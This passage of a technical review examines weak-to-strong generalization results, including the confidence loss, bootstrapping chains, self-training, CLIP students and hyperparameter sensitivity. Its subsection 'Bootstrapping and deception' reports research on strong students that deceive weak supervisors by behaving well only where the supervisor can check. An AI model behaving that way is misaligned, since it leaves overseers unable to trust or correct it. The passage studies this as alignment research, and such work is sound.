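| Original AlexNets | Confidence loss | +1.2 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Original AlexNets | Bootstrapping | +1.9 | +3.0 | +0.3 |
| Three architectures | Confidence loss | −3.7 | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| Three architectures | Bootstrapping | +0.4 | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| AlexNets with different data | Confidence loss | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| AlexNets with different data | Bootstrapping | +1.1 | +2.1 | −0.2 |

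Bootstrapping beat naive training in seven of the nine cases, with an average gain of 1.1 points. The confidence loss beat naive training in five, with an average change of −0.2 points. The loss's effect seems to depend more on the dataset than on the supervisor, since it always helped a little on Camelyon17 and always hurt on FMoW. The student's lead over its supervisor doesn't fully explain the loss's effect, because on iWildCam with the last group, the loss added 1.9 points even though the naive student was more than 5 points worse than its supervisor.

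These gains are small compared with the damage from the shift itself. Jeon and colleagues also tested naive training on ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Averaged over two sets of supervisors, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19. AlexNet was right on only about 4% of images with impulse noise, so its labels contained little information for any technique to use. Naive training on better labels, averaged from three AlexNets, beat both techniques on all three shifted datasets, although the comparison isn't like-for-like because it uses more supervisors.

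A distribution shift can also be a change in how often a misleading feature appears. In the Waterbirds image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) varies how common exceptions to this pattern are in each model's training data. When exceptions were rare in the supervisor's data, the naive student gained most if they were similarly rare in its own images, and gained less as they became more common. In the paper's theory, if the supervisor and student represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways, the student's error from that feature grows with the square of the difference between the shares of exceptions in their training data.

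The paper's remedy is to retrain the student on the weak labels of the images it is most confident about, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons with naive training. The result is only indirect evidence for the auxiliary confidence loss, because the retraining uses the student's confidence to select weak labels and never uses the student's own answers as labels.

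### Text and preferences in the same experiments

Jeon and colleagues also tested both techniques on text, and neither did well. They used Amazon reviews, with a distribution shift between reviewers, and medical exam questions, for which the supervisor was trained on Indian exams and the student on American ones. In the Amazon experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, bootstrapping used a 3-billion-parameter intermediate model. The figures are averages over three runs, again with PGR in parentheses.

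| Data | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, shifted | Llama 1B → 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% (10.9%) | 68.2% (0.5%) | 68.6% (10.6%) | 72.2% |
| Amazon, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% (30.4%) | 67.1% (17.6%) | 67.8% (32.6%) | 70.8% |
| Amazon, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% (49.7%) | 70.8% (48.0%) | 70.0% (39.2%) | 75.7% |
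| Medical, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 7B | 25.7% | 26.0% (17.9%) | 26.3% (30.5%) | 25.8% (5.3%) | 27.6% |
| Medical, shifted | Qwen 0.5B → Meditron 70B | 25.7% | 27.6% (17.5%) | 27.5% (17.2%) | 27.3% (15.2%) | 36.4% |
| Amazon, not shifted | Llama 1B → 8B | 69.7% | 70.2% (31.0%) | 70.0% (17.3%) | 70.1% (20.0%) | 71.3% |
| Amazon, not shifted | Qwen 0.5B → 7B | 67.7% | 68.6% (52.6%) | 68.2% (27.4%) | 68.3% (36.0%) | 69.4% |

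Each technique did worse than naive training in six of the seven rows. The confidence loss improved on naive training only with Meditron 7B, by 0.3 points of accuracy. That amounted to almost 13 points of PGR because the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling was just 1.9 points. Bootstrapping improved on naive training only with Qwen 7B under shift, by 0.1 points.

Most of the drops in accuracy are also small, but they are probably not all noise. In the four Amazon settings with published standard deviations, the confidence loss reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is at least three standard errors each time. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but accuracy fell in all four settings. In six of the seven rows, the naive student was less than 2 points more accurate than its supervisor, so the confidence loss had little advantage to reinforce. In the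 seventh, Qwen 14B, the student led by 4.6 points, and the confidence loss still lowered accuracy slightly.

Another test used different pairs of models and no bootstrapping. The confidence loss gave a higher average PGR than naive training for all four image pairs and a lower one for all four text pairs. The image averages appear to include ImageNet, which may account for much of the difference.

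In their experiment on preferences, Jeon and colleagues trained the student to write better responses, using a smaller model's judgements of which response was better. They left out the confidence loss because the two models produce different kinds of output, and bootstrapping because it did not suit the task. This experiment therefore provides no evidence about either technique.

### CLIP students

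*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, as the student on DomainNet, a dataset of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The supervisor and student were given images in the same style, so there was no shift between them, though some styles may be very different from CLIP's training data.

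They trained CLIP in two ways. One adds a linear layer to the image features. The other learns a *prompt*, a short sequence of vectors that goes in front of each class name before CLIP compares the name with the image.

There are also two possible baselines. As Li and colleagues describe it, ordinary cross-entropy gives each image a single class as its label. *Knowledge distillation* trains the student to match the supervisor's full set of probabilities, which is closer to naive fine-tuning on soft labels. The choice matters because distillation beat cross-entropy by an average of 3.4 points with a linear layer and 5.4 with a prompt. The table compares distillation with the confidence loss.

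| Style | Supervisor | Linear layer, distillation | Linear layer, confidence loss | Prompt, distillation | Prompt, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2% | 70.7% | 67.4% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| Infograph | 31.7% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 36.0% | 21.0% |
| Painting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Quickdraw | 46.7% | 48.2% | 30.6% | 47.3% | 43.6% |
| Real | 85.1% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 83.9% |
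| Sketch | 52.3% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 59.9% | 58.5% |

The confidence loss did worse than distillation in nine of the 12 comparisons. It gained less than 0.4 points in each of the other three, while its largest deficits were more than 17 points. It did better than ordinary cross-entropy in eight of the 12, so for most styles, whether it helps depends on the baseline. On Infograph and Quickdraw, it did worse than both baselines.

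Those two styles had the least accurate supervisors, and Li and colleagues report that CLIP is also poor at recognising Quickdraw's sketches before any training. The loss may have reinforced bad early guesses until the student settled on a few classes. The Quickdraw results fit this explanation. The drop was 17.6 points with a new linear layer, which has to learn every class from scratch, but only 3.7 points with a prompt, which starts with CLIP's knowledge of the class names. On Infograph, however, the drop was about the same with either method, so the starting point cannot fully explain the drops.

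Results were similar with five other supervisors on Clipart, including three ResNets. When the student trained a linear layer, the confidence loss lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.4 points compared with distillation, across all five supervisors. With a prompt, it raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points, again across all five. The naive linear student beat four of these supervisors by more than 8 points, so the link between a large lead over the supervisor and a gain from the confidence loss doesn't hold here.

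The loss looked better in two further tests. With two CLIP students built on vision transformers (ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16), it beat distillation on Clipart by 1.6 to 2.2 points under both training methods. These students had higher ceilings than the one in the main test, so their own answers were probably more reliable. On OfficeHome, which has images of everyday objects in four styles, the loss did better in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Li and colleagues used five random seeds but give no error bars in their tables, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are meaningful. The collapses on Infograph and Quickdraw are much too large to dismiss, and they recur in a second set of DomainNet results.

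### The adaptive confidence loss

The fixed α gives the student's answer the same weight on every image. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight β that varies from image to image. Let p be the student's probability for its own top class and q its probability for the supervisor's top class. Their formula then simplifies to

β = q / (p + q)

If the two models agree, p and q are equal and β is 0.5. If the student assigns a probability of 0.8 to its own class and 0.1 to the supervisor's class, β is 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

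Guo and colleagues wanted the student to learn when to trust its own predictions over the supervisor's. The printed formula for β does nearly the opposite, because β never exceeds 0.5 and is smallest when the student disagrees most confidently with the supervisor. The code might differ from the formula, but their measurements of β fit it, since the share of images with β = 0.5 grew as the student came to agree with its supervisor.

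Most of their experiments also gave the student correct labels, so those experiments don't test weak-to-strong training. Seven comparisons used weak labels alone, five of them on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The fixed confidence loss beat distillation in six of the seven, and its average advantage across all seven was 0.4 points. The adaptive loss beat the fixed one in all seven, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The consistency suggests a real but small advantage in that setting.

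It is less clear how far the CIFAR-100 results apply to weak-to-strong training. The experiments follow the conventions of distillation research, where teacher and student usually learn from the same images and the student has no pretraining. If these experiments did the same, the weak labels were much more accurate than the supervisor's test score suggests, and the student had no prior knowledge to use.

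The adaptive loss's advantage over the fixed loss mostly disappeared when Jeon and colleagues tested both. Across their 11 image and text settings, the adaptive loss beat the fixed loss in two, tied in one and did worse in eight. It also did worse than naive training in all seven text settings, as it had in Lang and colleagues' SciQ test with a GPT-2 supervisor.

The adaptive loss was safer than the fixed loss with CLIP. Li and colleagues found that, with a linear layer, it scored 33.8% on Infograph and 47.8% on Quickdraw, compared with 18.4% and 30.6% for the fixed loss. Those scores are close to distillation's, as expected, because the adaptive formula gives little weight to the student's confident disagreements. That low weight could also explain why the adaptive loss gained less than the fixed loss on ImageNet. It doesn't explain the results on OfficeHome, where the adaptive loss beat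 the fixed one in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

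## When does bootstrapping through intermediate models help?

Bootstrapping helps most when a student learns much more from a slightly weaker supervisor than from a much weaker one. In the 2023 weak-to-strong generalization paper, its clearest success was on chess puzzles, which fit this description. It helped only slightly on text and not at all on reward modeling. Later experiments suggest it helped less there because each model in the chain passes on the errors it has learned, and the next model may copy these more readily than it would copy the original supervisor's errors.

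### The procedure

The idea is older than weak-to-strong experiments. Alignment researchers had suggested that people could first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use that model to help align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues turned this into an experiment:

1. Train the smallest model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune the next larger model on those labels.
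3. Have that model label another set of new examples, and fine-tune the next larger model on those.
4. Continue up to the strong student.

Only the first model is trained on correct labels. The final student is trained the same way as a naive one, except that its labels come from a model much closer to it in size.

As in ordinary weak-to-strong training, each labelling model must label examples it has not trained on, so Burns and colleagues used a new set of 50,000 chess puzzles for every step. A chain of three steps used 150,000 weakly labelled puzzles, versus 50,000 for naive training, but the final student trained on only 50,000.

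### The 2023 chess test

The chess games in the models' pretraining data came from players with an Elo rating of at least 1800, roughly the level of a strong club player. These players didn't always make the best move, whereas the solution to each puzzle, taken from the chess website Lichess, is the best move. Each model was given the moves leading up to the puzzle's position and wrote the next one, which counted as correct only if it matched the solution.

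Each chain had two intermediate models between the supervisor and the final student. Accuracy levelled off under naive training as the gap between student and supervisor widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising with each larger student. PGR improved most for the larger students. Burns and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact figures.

They expected this result because naive PGR on chess was higher for small supervisor-student gaps than for large ones, so several small steps should recover more of the gap than a single large one.

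Overfitting may also have contributed. The chess students made five passes through their data without early stopping, while the text students made two passes and stopped early, and the reward models made one pass. A naive chess student therefore had more chances to learn its supervisor's mistakes, and a better stopping rule might have produced some of the same gain with less compute.

Some students trained naively on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning, so part of the gain from bootstrapping may only restore ability that naive training had destroyed. A student that beats naive training but not the model without fine-tuning would have no practical use, so a re-test should also report the score without fine-tuning.

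The most favourable result for bootstrapping comes from chess puzzles, using models that OpenAI has not released. Neither EleutherAI nor Jeon and colleagues, who tried bootstrapping on images and text, tested chess, so their experiments cannot confirm or refute that result. The puzzles are public, and a chain of the same length would need about 205,000 of them, including 50,000 to train the supervisor and 5,000 for testing. Finding a family of open models in four sizes, all pretrained on enough chess to play reasonably well, would probably be harder.

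### Text and reward modeling

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on text and none on reward modeling. They describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures. They had initially seen positive results with linear probes, which suggests that probe results poorly predict how large the gain will be with full fine-tuning. In Jeon and colleagues' later experiments on text, bootstrapping did worse than naive training in six of seven settings.

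Burns and colleagues find the contrast with chess intuitive. As the gap between supervisor and student widened, naive PGR rose on text and stayed about the same on reward modeling, so short steps did not have the advantage they had in chess.

This explains the text results well but only partly explains the reward modeling results, because a chain should still beat a single jump if short and long steps recover the same share of their gaps.

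### A simple model of the chain

A small calculation shows why. It is only an illustration, with invented scores. Suppose that each step recovers a fixed share r of the gap between the labelling model's score and the ceiling of the model being trained:

new score = old score + r × (ceiling − old score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 40 and the next three models have ceilings of 50, 60 and 70. If each student recovers a fraction r = 0.4 of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling, training the largest model directly on the weak supervisor's labels gives 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 52. Bootstrapping through the two intermediate models gives 44, then 50.4, then 58.2. With r = 0.1, direct training gives 43 and bootstrapping gives 45.6.

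The chain finishes higher than the single jump for any positive r below 1. Its last step and the single jump close the same share r of the distance to 70, but the last step starts from a better labelling model, since the earlier steps have already improved on the original supervisor, even if only slightly. If r is negative, meaning that students end up worse than their supervisors, the losses add up along the chain. With r = −0.1, the single jump gives 37 and the chain gives 33.6.

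In practice, short and long steps may recover different shares. The table shows what happens in three cases that roughly resemble the 2023 settings.

| Pattern | Share recovered by one long jump | Share recovered by each short step | Score after one jump | Score after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps recover more (chess) | 10% | 40% | 43.0 | 58.2 |
| Both recover the same (reward modeling) | 10% | 10% | 43.0 | 45.6 |
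| Long jumps recover more (text) | 40% | 20% | 52.0 | 50.5 |

On text, each short step would have to recover more than about 23% for the chain to help, so it is unsurprising that bootstrapping sometimes helps a little and sometimes hurts.

For reward modeling, the model predicts that bootstrapping should raise PGR from 10% to about 19%, but Burns and colleagues saw no improvement. For the chain to do no better than the single jump, each step would have to recover only about 5%, half as much as the jump. Yet naive PGR was roughly 10% regardless of the size of the gap. The supervisors in those naive experiments had learned from correct labels, whereas the later labelling models in a chain have learned from weak ones. This suggests that a step recovers less when its labels come from a model that was itself weakly supervised.

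But the null result is weak evidence for this, because the predicted gain in accuracy is small. If the supervisor's accuracy were ten points below the final ceiling, a rise in PGR from 10% to 19% would add only 0.9 points, which preliminary experiments could easily miss.

### Why later steps might recover less

A student improves on its supervisor by failing to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. It tends to drop the ones that are hard to learn, so when it labels data for the next model, the mistakes left in its labels are mostly the easier ones. One pretrained model has already learned these mistakes, so the next model can probably learn them too.

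In one experiment with artificial labels, Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 300 of a model's internal features for SciQ questions, then randomly flipped some of its labels. A student with access to all the features learned from these noisy labels and came close to the original classifier's accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones. In this extreme case, a second student trained on the first one's labels would have had no random errors left to remove, so the second step would have recovered almost nothing.

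Real supervisors' errors are neither purely random nor perfectly easy to copy, so later steps could still recover some performance. A larger model might also reject errors that a smaller one accepted. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. This could count against a chain, because its first student is small and may copy many of its supervisor's mistakes into the labels used to train later models.

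That cannot be decisive, since larger students also agreed less with their supervisors on chess, where bootstrapping worked. But disagreement is less informative in chess, because a student that rejects a bad move can choose another bad one, while a student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right.

Jeon and colleagues' ImageNet results give a rough estimate of how much a later step can lose. The ViT student recovered 61% of its gap when it learned directly from AlexNet. When it learned from the ResNet-50 student, it recovered only about 30%, assuming the ResNet-50 student's accuracy was about 62%.

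### Self-training

In self-training, a model or a fresh copy of it learns from the model's own predictions. Unlike bootstrapping, self-training never involves a larger model. Some researchers call it "self-bootstrapping", but Burns and colleagues use that term for one form of the confidence loss.

Self-training is still a useful test of whether later rounds recover as much as the first, and experiments show nothing like the improvement the step model predicts. With r = 0.4, a large model that starts at 52 after learning from the weak supervisor would reach 59.2 after one round of self-training and 63.5 after two. It would overtake the chain of smaller models and, with enough rounds, get arbitrarily close to the ceiling without any new correct labels.

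EleutherAI tried two rounds of what it calls strong-to-strong training. After the student had learned from the weak labels, the researchers had it relabel its own training set and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They then repeated the process. They reasoned that a copy would do no worse than the first student if it imitated that student perfectly, and might drop some of the student's remaining errors if it didn't. The copies did not consistently outperform the original student.

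EleutherAI also warns that over many more rounds, the student might converge on whatever pattern is most natural to the pretrained model, whether or not it is related to the task.

Unlike in the chess chain, the student in this experiment relabelled the examples it had just trained on. Its new labels were therefore probably closer to the supervisor's than its labels for unseen examples would have been, so self-training on fresh data could do somewhat better.

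Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities*, found a clearer negative result. They trained Qwen-1.5 models on eight datasets at once, covering skills such as mathematics, planning, fact-checking and reasoning about time. Models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters supervised students of 1.8, 4 and 7 billion respectively. Each student then relabelled its training data, and a second version of the student, trained on the new labels, got fewer answers right than the first.

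This is surprising because the first student's labels were more accurate than the supervisor's. More accurate labels seem to have produced a worse student in the ImageNet chain too. Zhou and colleagues also trained students on a combination of the two sets of labels. These students did better than those trained on the first student's labels alone, but no better than those trained on the supervisor's labels.

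Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the student's own labels. They point out that the first student got some answers wrong that its supervisor had got right, but this is weak evidence for overconfidence because any imperfect student will do the same. Their label format may also have contributed. The models wrote out only their most likely answer, so the next student was trained on low-confidence answers as if they were certain, whereas soft labels would have preserved the uncertainty.

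In the same study, students generally did better with labels from larger supervisors. This seems to support bootstrapping, but those supervisors had all learned from correct labels. An intermediate model in a chain may be just as accurate and still be a worse teacher, because it has inherited errors that the next model can easily learn. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this directly by passing labels up a chain of their models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, but they report only single steps.

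### Bootstrapping a writing style

Bootstrapping can also fail because it passes on too much of what the supervisor does. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) tried to teach GPT-4o-mini to write like a pirate. Four smaller models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, were told to answer questions as pirates, and GPT-4o-mini learned from their answers without being given that instruction. GPT-4o-mini should have learned the style but not the factual errors. For example, one supervisor greeted the user with "Ahoy, me hearties!" and then named John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film.

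The bootstrapping experiment used the supervisor to train GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was then used to train GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so the chain increases in ability but not necessarily in size.

The researchers could not use the confidence loss because OpenAI does not let outside users change the loss when they fine-tune these models. As a substitute, they included each question in the training data twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own answer.

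They compared both techniques with their own method, *refinement*. In refinement, the strong model sees a few of the supervisor's answers as examples, writes new answers to the other training questions in the same way, and then trains on those.

GPT-4o graded the students' answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 100 from AlpacaEval, which contains general requests. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 for content (mainly accuracy) and from 1 to 10 for style. Each cell gives the content score followed by the style score.

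| Benchmark | Supervisor | Bootstrapping | Data doubling | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 | 7.33 / 7.99 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma 2B | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 | 7.07 / 7.70 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 | 7.07 / 7.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Falcon 7B | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 | 7.58 / 5.70 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama 2 7B | 6.14 / 8.65 | 8.58 / 2.42 | 8.08 / 6.71 |
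| AlpacaEval | Gemma 2B | 7.03 / 8.31 | 8.33 / 3.14 | 8.12 / 6.26 |
| AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B | 4.59 / 7.30 | 8.26 / 2.74 | 8.26 / 5.74 |
| AlpacaEval | Falcon 7B | 3.19 / 3.66 | 7.41 / 2.84 | 8.20 / 4.10 |

Bootstrapping transferred the style well with three of the four supervisors, but its content scores were the lowest of the three methods in every row. They averaged 3.8 on TruthfulQA and 5.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.3 and 8.2 for refinement. With Falcon as the supervisor, the bootstrapped student had neither good content nor good style.

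The table omits naive fine-tuning, which Somerstep and colleagues show only in plots. They conclude that bootstrapping partly protects against the loss of accuracy but still corrupts the strong model too much. So bootstrapping probably beat naive fine-tuning on content, though it is hard to judge by how much.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that a weakly supervised student should beat the same strong model without weak supervision, not just its supervisor. The bootstrapped students clearly fail that test on content. Refined students scored close to or above the untrained model, so the untrained model probably scored around 7 on TruthfulQA and 8 on AlpacaEval.

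Their theory helps explain the trade-off between content and style. In a simplified linear version of the problem, fine-tuning leaves the student at roughly a weighted average of its supervisor and its own earlier behaviour:

student = (supervisor + η × earlier behaviour) / (1 + η)

Here η is how strongly the model is pulled towards its earlier behaviour. The student picks up both the supervisor's style and its errors when η is small, and little of either when η is large. No value of η gives the student the style without the errors, because the average affects both in the same way.

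Data doubling works like an increase in η, which fits its high content scores and low style scores. By the same formula, a longer chain should also dilute the supervisor's influence. With η = 1, the supervisor's weight is one half after one step and one quarter after two. The bootstrapped students' strong pirate style suggests that this influence was diluted little, at least with the three better supervisors, so the students learned the supervisors' errors along with the style.

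The data-doubling results are weak evidence about the real confidence loss. That loss uses the student's current prediction, which changes during training, whereas data doubling added fixed answers from the strong model, presumably in its ordinary style. A student that trains on a pirate answer and an ordinary answer to the same question learns to produce both, so the method almost guarantees a low style score.

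The bootstrapping result is more relevant, but it comes from a task where the supervisor's answers were useful only for their style. On a chess puzzle or a science question, a more accurate intermediate model can correct some of the supervisor's answers without losing anything of value. Each grade also comes from only 100 questions and has no error bars.

### Bootstrapping and deception

An intermediate model might also make a student safer, even where it adds little accuracy. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studies students that deceive their supervisors by behaving as intended in cases the supervisor understands and misbehaving in others. This problem was worse when the student was much more capable than its supervisor, so the paper also tests bootstrapping through an intermediate model.

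The researchers used Mistral-7B as the final student. For each weak supervisor, they tried every available model between it and Mistral-7B as the single intermediate model, and compared the results with direct supervision. The intermediate model improved generalization and consistently lowered the deception scores. This result favours bootstrapping with just two steps, and it agrees with the chess test. But the reduction in deception was only partial, and the researchers claim that bootstrapping mitigates it "to some extent".

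One proposed explanation for why bootstrapping can reduce deception is that the intermediate model understands some cases that the weak supervisor does not, which leaves the student fewer cases in which it can deceive. This is plausible, but it assumes that the intermediate model labels those extra cases honestly. The weak supervisor that trained it could not check them, so the intermediate model had the same opportunity to deceive as the final student. A direct test would measure the intermediate model's deception on these cases before using its labels to train another model.

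## How much do settings, tuning and random seeds change the verdict?

Most differences between the confidence loss and naive fine-tuning are a point or two of accuracy, and different settings or unlucky seeds could reverse many of them. They are much less likely to explain the drops of more than 17 points that Li and colleagues saw with CLIP students. Burns and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their largest students, but no re-test in the table below reports an α above 0.5.

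### The settings side by side

The table compares the original text experiments with four re-tests. A dash marks a setting that the study's main text does not give.

| Setting | Burns and colleagues, text | EleutherAI | Lang and colleagues | *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum α | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |
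| Rounding threshold | half of each batch counts as "yes" | median of the last 32 predictions | share of "yes" set by the weak labels (code default) | – | – |
| Warm-up | first 20% of training | – | first 10% (code default) | – | – |
| Batch size | 32 | 32, processed one at a time | 32 | 16 | – |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | tuned |
| Weights trained | all | LoRA, rank 8 | all | – | new linear layer (images) |
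| Early stopping | on weak labels | on weak labels | – | – | length of training chosen by validation loss |
| Metric | accuracy | ROC AUC | accuracy | accuracy | accuracy |
| Runs per setting | – | – | – | 3 | 10 (images), 3 (text) |
| Supervisor | smaller models of the GPT-4 family | 0.5B | 0.1B or 1.8B | GPT-2 models from 0.1B | AlexNet; 0.5B or 1B |
| Student | larger models of the same family | 8B | 14B | GPT-2 models up to 1.5B | DINO ViT-B/8; 7B to 70B |

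(B stands for billions of parameters. Lang and colleagues also list an α of 0.9, but that is a weight in their own method.)

No two columns in the table match, so when two re-tests disagree, there are usually several possible reasons. The gaps in the table also matter, because nobody can exactly repeat a test of the confidence loss without knowing the threshold rule and the warm-up, two settings that naive fine-tuning doesn't have.

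### How much α changes the method

At α = 0.2, a student can overrule its supervisor only when the supervisor is close to undecided. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* therefore tests a much milder version of the 2023 method, and the small gain it reports is weak evidence about the stronger version.

The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 is less obvious, because with soft labels the student's prediction can outweigh even a confident supervisor's label at both values. The table shows the training target when the student's prediction rounds to "yes" and the supervisor's label gives "no" the higher probability.

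| Weak label | Target at α = 0.2 | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

When a student trained with α = 0.5 answers "yes" and a very confident supervisor says "no", the student's prediction settles at 0.51, only 0.01 above 0.5. If the student is sure about most other examples, the batch threshold will lie somewhere in the middle, and 0.51 could fall on either side of it. A prediction below the threshold rounds to "no", which drops the target from 0.51 to 0.01. With α = 0.75, the prediction settles at 0.76, where a small shift in the threshold is much less likely to flip it to "no".

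The re-tests at α = 0.5 probably protect fewer of the student's disagreements than the 2023 runs with GPT-4 did. Their setting matches the original runs with smaller students, which also used 0.5 and did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. A higher α also protects more of the student's mistakes, so raising it to 0.75 might not help small open models. Training the same student with both values would separate the effect of α from that of model size.

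### Small batches make the threshold noisy

Random batches rarely contain exactly as many "yes" as "no" examples, so the half-and-half rule gives some examples the wrong rounded label. On average, the share of these errors is smaller in larger batches.

| Batch size | Rounded labels that are wrong for a student that ranks every example correctly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 19% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |
| 220 | 3% |

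Burns and colleagues used batches of 220 for reward modeling, so this noise would have been small if they had applied the loss there. With batches of 16, the noise is about 40% higher than in their text experiments.

Each error distorts the target more when α is high. Suppose the weak label is 0.9 and the rule wrongly rounds the student's prediction to "no". The target still favours "yes" at α = 0.2, where it is 0.72, but it favours "no" at α = 0.5 (0.45) and α = 0.75 (0.225). Lowering α when batches are small is therefore a sensible precaution, though it also removes most of the loss's intended effect. A larger batch would reduce the noise without weakening that effect.

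A reported batch size can also understate the noise in the threshold. Researchers with limited memory often process a batch in small pieces and add up the gradients before updating the model. If their code sets the threshold separately for each piece, the threshold for a reported batch of 32 could be as noisy as one for a batch of four. EleutherAI's running median avoids this problem and should be about as noisy as the threshold for a true batch of 32.

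The released code that Lang and colleagues used sets the threshold for each batch from the share of "yes" answers in the weak labels. This can reduce the noise, because the share rises when a batch contains more "yes" examples, but it depends on the supervisor being able to tell "yes" examples from "no" examples. If the supervisor is close to guessing, its labels have nearly the same average in every batch and can't correct the threshold.

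### LoRA, linear layers and stopping rules

EleutherAI's use of LoRA is probably not a major reason for its small effect. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks to keep naive students from imitating weak labels, and found no improvement over ordinary naive fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two other common ways to limit overfitting, did not help significantly either. These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers warn that they did not tune every method well.

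Training only a new linear layer instead of the whole model is a bigger change. The image results in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* come from training a linear layer on a frozen model, so they are weak evidence about full fine-tuning on the same images.

The stopping rule matters because naive students often get worse late in training. In that paper, Jeon and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length by validation loss. They do not specify in the main text whether the validation images had weak or correct labels. Correct labels would give the naive student an unusually good stopping rule and so shrink the confidence loss's advantage.

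### How many runs are enough?

Most re-tests have too few runs to detect the effects they are looking for. In Cui and colleagues' text experiments, accuracy typically varied by about 0.8 points (one standard deviation) between seeds. If that is representative, and a technique really adds one point of accuracy, the chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level is:

- about 14% with one run per method
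- about 33% with three
- about 80% with ten.

Detecting a half-point gain with the same 80% chance would take about 40 runs per method. Finding "no significant difference" in three runs is therefore almost no evidence against a gain this small. The same calculation applies to harm, so a one-point drop in a single run is also weak evidence that a method hurts.

EleutherAI does not report repeated seeds, but it tested 21 datasets, and some of the noise averages out across them. That is probably a better use of computation than ten runs on two datasets for finding out whether the loss helps on a typical dataset. Repeated runs are more useful for explaining a particular result, such as the drop in accuracy on BoolQ.

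The supervisor's seed also matters because it affects the weak labels, and through them every student. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 supervisors that differed only in their seeds and found that their accuracy varied much more under distribution shift than without it, and that more accurate supervisors tended to produce more accurate students. An experiment that repeats only the student's training with a single supervisor will therefore understate how much the results could change in a replication.

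### Who tunes the baselines?

In most re-tests, the confidence loss and bootstrapping are baselines for a new method, and researchers have more reason to tune the method they are proposing. Lang and colleagues ran the confidence loss with the default settings of OpenAI's code. For their own method, they could choose the extra dataset that teaches the student to recognise which questions it can answer. They report three choices, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor:

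| Method | SciQ | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss, default settings | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Their method, extra data from ARC | 90.6% | 83.4% |
| Their method, extra data from CosmosQA | 90.7% | 83.2% |
| Their method, extra data from Winogrande | 89.8% | 83.0% |

The main results use ARC. With Winogrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, instead, the lead over the confidence loss on SciQ falls from 1.1 points to 0.3. Trying a few other settings for α or the warm-up might have closed the remaining gap.

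This bias is less serious when comparing the confidence loss with naive fine-tuning, because both are baselines in these papers and researchers promoting a third method have little reason to favor either. But untuned comparisons probably still understate how well the confidence loss can perform, since it has an α, a threshold and a warm-up that can be set badly, and naive fine-tuning has none of these. Reporting choices can also favor the confidence loss. Xu and colleagues tried six versions of it and reported the best, but had no equivalent set of versions to choose from for naive fine-tuning.

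Burns and colleagues had the opposite incentive, since they were proposing the techniques. But they tuned only on smaller models and eight of the 22 text datasets, so GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets gave a fairly clean test.

Their results are hard to check dataset by dataset, however, because they replaced the dataset names in their plots with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. A researcher who finds that the loss hurts performance on BoolQ, for example, cannot look up whether it also did so in 2023.

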